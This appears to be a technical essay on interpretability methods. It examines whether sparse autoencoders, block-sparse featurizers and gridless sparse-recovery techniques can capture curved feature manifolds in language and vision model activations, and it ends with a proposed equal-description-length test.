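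The autoencoder reconstructs all pairwise products x_i x_j of the activation's entries instead of the activation itself. An activation with 768 entries has 589,824 such products, but an algebraic rearrangement of the loss avoids computing them one by one. The products are the same for x and −x, so they don't determine the sign of the activation. If x is the sum of two features, m₁ + m₂, the products also include terms that mix m₁ with m₂, so the features no longer contribute separately. Quadratic units are therefore better suited to describing the shape of a feature than to splitting an activation into its parts.

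### What a subspace leaves out

A block identifies the subspace that contains a curve but not the curve itself. Every point in the subspace gets the same penalty, including points that the network never produces. Steering in a straight line inside a block can therefore leave the curve. To steer the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues fitted a flexible grid to the points that occurred within a block and then moved along that grid. The generated images changed smoothly, but the researchers gave no numerical comparison with SAEs.

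A block also returns a single vector when two values of the same feature are present. If the curve bends through enough dimensions, that vector may contain enough information to separate the values, as in the earlier example with two harmonics, but separating them would require a second step that uses the shape of the curve.

The coordinates inside a block have no fixed meaning either, because rotating the directions and the code together gives the same reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to each block's contributions and read the code along the resulting axes. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, these axes are also arbitrary, because all directions in the plane have the same variance. Dalili and Mahdavi list the lack of an interpretable coordinate system as a limitation of their method and rely partly on manual inspection.

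Finally, the user has to choose the block size. Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks of six directions for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral, and their nuclear norm can make a block use fewer directions but not more. Blocks that are too small split a feature again, while large ones can hold several features. Regrouping SAE directions by joint activity, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, allows groups of different sizes but is limited by the tiling the SAE learned. Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers only on image models and suspect that blocks would suit language or video poorly, because features there may also have a structure in time.

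## Which assumptions of gridless recovery hold for activations?

Gridless methods could in principle do better than blocks because, unlike blocks, they use the shape of a curve. But their guarantees depend on assumptions that suit antenna and microscope data, and activations meet only some of them.

| Assumption | Tones and similar signals | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for a(θ) is known | Yes, from physics | No |
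| Active parameters are well separated | Depends on the signal | Irrelevant if each curve contributes one value |
| The sign of the weights is known | In some applications | Probably positive, but untested |
| Any multiple of an atom can occur | Yes | Unclear |
| The noise is small and unstructured | Often | No, because it includes missing features |
| Each atom has few parameters | Usually | Plausible, but there may be thousands of curves |

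### What data can reveal about a single curve

The most serious problem is that we don't have a formula for the curve. Suppose a learner has unlimited noiseless points from one curve a(z), and let v be any smooth, invertible relabelling of the values. The curve s → a(v(s)) passes through the same points, and if s = v⁻¹(z), it produces each point as often as the original does. For example, labelling a temperature curve in degrees or in the logarithm of degrees gives the same curve. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to explain why data alone can't identify the coordinates of a general nonlinear model.

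According to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), under mild conditions the data do determine the set of points on the curve or surface. This is enough for sparse recovery, because the atomic norm depends only on the set of atoms and not on their labels.

One can also choose a coordinate by convention. The obvious choice is length along the curve, which can be computed from the activations alone once a starting point and direction are chosen. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows, for surfaces as well as curves, that if the true map from values to data preserves small distances, a learner that also preserves them recovers the values up to a linear transformation. If the map only roughly preserves them, the recovery is approximate. But distances in a network may not match the scale we use. In GPT-2, years are spaced further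 apart along the curve towards the present, so length doesn't correspond directly to the calendar year, and reading years off the curve requires labels.

### Sums of curves

Activations are sums, which creates two further ambiguities. The first is that adding a fixed vector to every point on one curve and subtracting it from every point on another shifts both curves but leaves all the sums unchanged. Modell therefore requires the estimated curve to have mean zero. If a feature is sometimes absent, the shift is no longer arbitrary, because the feature must contribute exactly zero when absent.

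The second ambiguity is mixing. If two curves are straight lines along u and v, then

z₁u + z₂v = ½(z₁ + z₂)(u + v) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(u − v),

so the lines along u + v and u − v explain the same data. Curvature removes this freedom. Suppose that the true model is a₁(z₁) + a₂(z₂), and that a learned model, also a sum of two curves with coordinates s₁ and s₂, reproduces the data exactly. Each true value is then some function of s₁ and s₂. In the learned model, the mixed second derivative with respect to s₁ and s₂ is zero. Written in terms of the true curves, this becomes

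a₁″ · (∂z₁/∂s₁)(∂z₁/∂s₂) + a₁′ · ∂²z₁/∂s₁∂s₂ + (the same two terms for a₂) = 0.

If the four vectors a₁′, a₁″, a₂′ and a₂″ are linearly independent, all four coefficients must be zero. Then (∂z₁/∂s₁)(∂z₁/∂s₂) = 0, which means that at any point z₁ depends on at most one of the learned coordinates. The same is true of z₂, so the learned model has separated the two features, at least locally.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove results of this kind for sums of any number of blocks that are "sufficiently nonlinear". They show that the blocks can be identified up to their order and an invertible change of coordinates within each one. The blocks' values may be statistically dependent, which matters for text because, for example, a film's year and genre are related. A learned sum can also produce combinations that never occurred in training. In their example, the learner never sees an image with two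 balls both high up, but can still generate one.

Several of the conditions fit language models poorly. The values must fill a region without isolated points, but weekdays take only seven values and character counts are whole numbers. The theory also assumes that every block is always present, while most features are absent from most activations. Sparsity might well help, since an activation with only one active feature directly shows a point on that feature's curve. However, these theorems don't use sparsity.

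### How researchers have learned atom families elsewhere

A continuous dictionary has to restrict its atoms to be useful. Soh and Chandrasekaran (2017), in *A Matrix Factorization Approach for Learning Semidefinite-Representable Regularizers*, point out two trivial solutions that arise otherwise. If every unit vector is an atom, any data point needs only one atom, and the same is true if the data points themselves are the atoms. They therefore restrict the atoms to linear images of rank-one matrices uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors with q entries, and learn the linear map from data. The resulting atomic norm can still be computed by semidefinite programming, and under suitable conditions their algorithm converges to the right norm from a good starting point. However, they focus on the case where q² exceeds the dimension of the data. For activations with 768 entries, q would be at least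 28 and the family of atoms could have up to 54 dimensions, whereas a curve has one.

Known symmetry is a much stronger restriction. In a recording of heartbeats, nobody knows the waveform in advance, but it can start at any moment, so every shifted copy of an atom should also be an atom. The effect of a shift is known, so only the template has to be learned. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) alternates between solving a convex program, which finds a succinct combination of shifted templates for each data point, and updating the templates by least squares with those combinations fixed. For continuous shifts, the convex program uses positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrices, as the atomic norm program for tones does.

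Soh generated synthetic data from three 30-entry templates and all their whole-number shifts. From 1,000 data points, the method with built-in shifts recovered the templates with a mean squared error of about 0.05. An ordinary dictionary with 90 free atoms had an error of about 0.2, which fell to 0.1 with ten times as much data. On 1,000 segments of an electrocardiogram, the learned template peaked at about 0.5 with only whole-sample shifts and at about 0.8 with continuous shifts. Soh suggests that a coarse set of shifts forces the template to be smoother so that its copies cover the data, though random initialization could also explain the difference.

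No comparable symmetry is known for a language model's curve of dates. One can try to learn the symmetry too. Transport operators, as *MANGO* (2024) describes them, are matrices that move a point along its manifold by the rule ẋ = Ax, where A is a weighted sum of a few learned matrices. This is less restrictive than it looks. Take a closed curve with finitely many harmonics,

a(θ) = Σ_k (cos kθ · u_k + sin kθ · v_k),

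with linearly independent vectors u_k and v_k. If Au_k = k v_k and Av_k = −k u_k, the rule moves a point around exactly this curve. *An Unsupervised Algorithm For Learning Lie Group Transformations* (2010) learned such operators from natural films, and *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space* (2019) learned them in the latent space of a neural network.

Training requires pairs of neighbouring points, such as frames a few time steps apart. For activations, these could come from prompts that differ only in a temperature. But A acts on the whole activation, so to change only the temperature, it must map every other feature's subspace to zero. If the subspaces overlap, as they must when their dimensions add up to more than the activation's dimension, such a matrix cannot exist for every feature.

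*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) starts from a finite dictionary instead. It learns ordinary sparse atoms from image patches and treats them as landmarks on a smooth surface, whose coordinates are the position, orientation and size of an edge. A linear map then places the landmarks so that the codes for successive video frames move in straight lines. Applied to a trained SAE, this method would organize the latents that tile a curve. It needs inputs that change gradually, and most text doesn't, although a character count does advance along its curve as a line fills up.

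Atlas autoencoders cover a manifold with several local coordinate systems, called charts. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues, 2026) trains one encoder and decoder per chart, assigns each data point to the chart whose encoder places it closest to the centre, then learns maps between overlapping charts. This handles shapes such as spheres, which no single flat coordinate system can cover without distortion. But it is a mixture in which each point comes from one chart, so it has the same trouble with sums of features as the mixture of factor analyzers. An atlas seems more useful inside a single block, after a block-sparse model has separated the features.

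One can also estimate part of the atom's shape as an extra parameter. Giard, De Castro and Marteau (2025), in *Gaussian Mixture Model with unknown diagonal covariances via continuous sparse regularization*, apply the BLASSO to Gaussian clusters of unknown widths. If the components are far enough apart and the sample is large enough, the BLASSO finds the right number of them with high probability, with errors in weights and parameters of order at most √(log n / n) for n data points. With a different penalty weight, the estimated density is accurate even without separation. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that a featurizer has found the correct atoms.

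This works because a width is one number per axis. A curve with a constant and three harmonics in a 768-dimensional activation space takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers to describe, which is too many to search over for each atom. But millions of activations share the same curve, so one can learn its shape once and then search only over the value.

### Has anyone tried curved atoms on activations?

Standard SAEs and the group lasso featurizer already use atomic norms in a loose sense, because the ℓ1 norm and the block norm are both atomic norms. For atoms on a learned curve, three searches of arXiv found no study that applies an atomic norm or the BLASSO to activations. The searches did not cover blogs and forums, where some interpretability research first appears.

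The closest work uses labels to fit curves. Modell's probe builds its functions of time from cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, with 280 knots and a penalty on sharp bends. The release dates supply the coordinate, so the problem of relabelling doesn't arise. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, includes a simpler method that averages the activations for each value of a concept, projects the averages onto a few principal components and draws a cubic spline through them. Both methods require the concept to be specified in advance. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) instead defines its atoms with formulas, but places their parameters on a grid. Its dictionaries are independent of the model, so they don't describe the model's own curves.

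Soh's alternating method suggests how an unsupervised version could work. Each curve would have the form a(θ) = Bt(θ), where t(θ) contains a constant and three harmonics and B is an unknown matrix. For fixed B, the non-negative sums of points on the curve correspond exactly to 4 × 4 Toeplitz matrices with no negative eigenvalues, so the constraint is small. Least squares could then update B. It is not known whether this alternation would find good curves when thousands of them overlap and most are absent from any given activation.

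### One value or several?

Separation matters only if an activation can contain two points from the same curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and Fel and colleagues assume it can't, but only as a working hypothesis.

An activation may contain several points from the same manifold. An attention head averages vectors from earlier positions with non-negative weights, so a head that attends equally to "Monday" and "Thursday" could write half of each point. In images, Chen and colleagues note that a patch of 16 × 16 pixels may contain several edges that move independently, so they describe the patch as several points on one manifold. I know of no measurement of how often this happens inside networks.

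If each curve contributes only one value, recovery never has to separate two neighbouring values on the same curve within an activation. The difficulty depends instead on how much the subspaces of different features overlap. Suppose we know which two features are active, and the largest correlation between unit vectors from their subspaces is c < 1. Separating their contributions then amplifies noise by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − c²). This is 1.15 for c = 0.5 and 2.3 for c = 0.9, so moderate overlap does little harm. Identifying the active features is harder, and the known guarantees for that step require much smaller correlations.

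Fel and colleagues expect training to keep the subspaces of features that occur together nearly separate, because shared directions cause interference. Where the subspaces do overlap, curved atoms could help, because a sum with fewer unknowns can still have a unique decomposition. Ten active features with six dimensions each have 60 coordinates in a block-sparse code, but only 20 unknowns if each feature is described by a strength and a position on a known curve.

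### Two values on a curve with three harmonics

Suppose that several values can occur at once on a closed curve, such as the one for orientation in InceptionV1. The first three harmonics of that curve account for most of its variance, which corresponds to a cutoff frequency of f_c = 3.

If the weights can have any sign, the best guess for the required separation is 1/f_c, or a third of a turn (120°). This is only a guide, because it comes from results for large f_c. The proven constant of 1.26 would give 151°, and the original constant of 2 would give 240°, which no two points on a circle can satisfy. The theorems behind both constants also require far more than three harmonics. Two values whose weights have opposite signs must be at least 60° apart, and this limit is more reliable because its argument holds for any f_c.

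With non-negative weights and no noise, up to three values are recoverable at any separation. If the curve has a constant coordinate, this follows directly from the earlier result. A curve centred at zero has no such coordinate, but a small change to the certificate fixes the problem. Let g be the product of squared sines that vanishes at the true values, and let ḡ be its average around the circle. The function

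q = 1 − g/ḡ

has no constant term, equals 1 at the true values and is smaller everywhere else. So the true values have the smallest total weight of all non-negative decompositions. The restriction to non-negative weights is necessary, because q may fall below −1, and a negative atom there would then make a cheaper decomposition possible.

Noise makes it hard to separate nearby values. If the three harmonics have the relative variances measured in InceptionV1 (59, 18 and 12) and the rest are ignored, the best single value misses 17% of the signal's energy when two equal values are 60° apart, but only 1% when they are 30° apart. Locating the two values is even harder. At 30°, replacing them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at slightly different positions changes the energy by only 0.2%. If a featurizer already leaves several percent of a feature's variance unexplained, a second value at that distance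 would barely improve its fit.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in a test on a disc. Two linear functions were enough to locate one point among 300 landmarks. To recover four points at once, they used 21 functions, including ones that vary rapidly across the disc, and the recovered positions were still slightly off.

Recovery is easier when a feature takes discrete values. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a curve with a constant and three harmonics, their vectors are linearly independent. Any mixture of days then has a unique set of weights, whatever their signs, and a dictionary of seven atoms is exact.

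### Fixed or free size

Gridless methods assume that an atom can appear with any weight. A point on a feature manifold may instead have a fixed size, so the feature is either absent or contributes exactly a(z). The definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* leaves this unclear. It requires the manifolds to be compact, which rules out unlimited scaling, but gives rays, which are unbounded, as a special case.

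Fixing the size of each point can make it possible to recover atoms that the atomic norm merges. On the plain circle, the atomic norm merged the atoms at 0° and 60° into one atom at 30° with a weight of 1.73. If every point must have length 1, a single atom can't produce their sum, and only one pair can. The two atoms must lie equally far on either side of 30°, and the length of the sum fixes the angle Δ between them, since 2 cos(Δ/2) = 1.73 gives Δ = 60°. However, requiring each weight to be 0 or 1 makes the problem non-convex.

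Free scaling also means that the set of possible activations depends only on the directions of the curve's points, so it doesn't fully determine the curve's shape. In a plane, for example, every closed curve that winds once around the origin produces the same set of possible activations, the whole plane.

This complicates the way Fel and colleagues interpret a block. They take the length of its code as the feature's strength, and the position within the block as the feature's value. Consider a circle of radius 1 whose centre is 0.8 from the origin. Its points lie between 0.2 and 1.8 from the origin, so the code's length changes ninefold as the value changes, even if the feature is equally present throughout. A method that keeps the longest blocks would tend to miss values whose points lie near the origin.

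The evidence so far suggests at least some scaling. In GPT-2, the weekday activations form something like a cone, and in DINOv3, the length of the lighting block varies with brightness. But each feature has to be checked separately to see whether its strength and value vary independently.

### Noise and the number of curves

*Off-the-grid learning of sparse mixtures from a continuous dictionary* (Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proves error bounds for a known one-parameter family with Gaussian, possibly correlated, noise. For activations, the noise is whatever the dictionary fails to explain. Shi and colleagues cite work that divides an SAE's residual into features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component, and errors the SAE introduces.

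Features missing from the dictionary can cause more false atoms than random noise of the same size. In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian noise of total length L has a correlation of about L/64 with any given unit-length atom, and its highest correlation over 500,000 unrelated atoms is about 0.08L. If a single missing feature has length L and its direction has a correlation of 0.3 with some atom, the feature's correlation with that atom is 0.3L, almost four times as high. A λ just large enough to suppress Gaussian noise will therefore let the BLASSO use false atoms to fit missing features like this one.

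The number of parameters is less of a concern, since a date needs one, a place two and a colour about three. But θ must also specify which curve the atom lies on. With 10,000 curves and a starting grid of 50 values on each, the search for the best atom requires 500,000 correlations per activation. That is about as much work as running the encoder of an SAE with 500,000 directions, which is feasible, but sliding Frank–Wolfe would have to repeat the search for every atom it adds.

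### A test at equal description length

Curved atoms should be worth their complexity only if they describe activations more compactly than subspaces do. The bit count that Fel and colleagues used for block size could show whether they do.

One could start with a trained block-sparse featurizer and fit a smooth curve to the points in each block. For each active block, the subspace model would transmit all b coordinates, while the curved model would transmit only a strength and a position. The curves need little extra storage. For a six-dimensional block in a 768-dimensional space, the directions take 4,608 numbers, and a curve with a constant and three harmonics adds 42. One could then give the curved model more blocks, or let more of them be active, until both models use the same number of bits, and compare their errors on new activations.

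The number of bits that a curve can save depends heavily on the permitted error. If the error is 20% of the variance, each Gaussian coordinate takes about 1.2 bits to transmit, so skipping four of six coordinates saves at most 4.6 bits per active feature. With 16 active features, that is about 74 bits, half the number needed to name 16 of 4,096 blocks. At an error of 1%, the maximum saving rises to 213 bits. A test at the 20% level, which Fel and colleagues used for DINOv3, could therefore easily miss a real curve. The savings also shrink if the points scatter widely around the curve.

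Two controls seem necessary. The first replaces the points in each block with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, on which a curve should have no advantage. The second fits the curve with a range of values left out, such as character counts from 60 to 69. If the feature is continuous, the fitted curve should pass close to the missing points. The curve's coordinate should have to put the values in the right order, but not to match the count.

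The same test could measure how many values an activation holds. The curved model could use a second point from the same curve, but the bits needed to encode that point's strength and position would count toward its total. If the second point often saves more bits than it adds on real activations, but not on artificial ones with a single value per curve, then separation matters after all.
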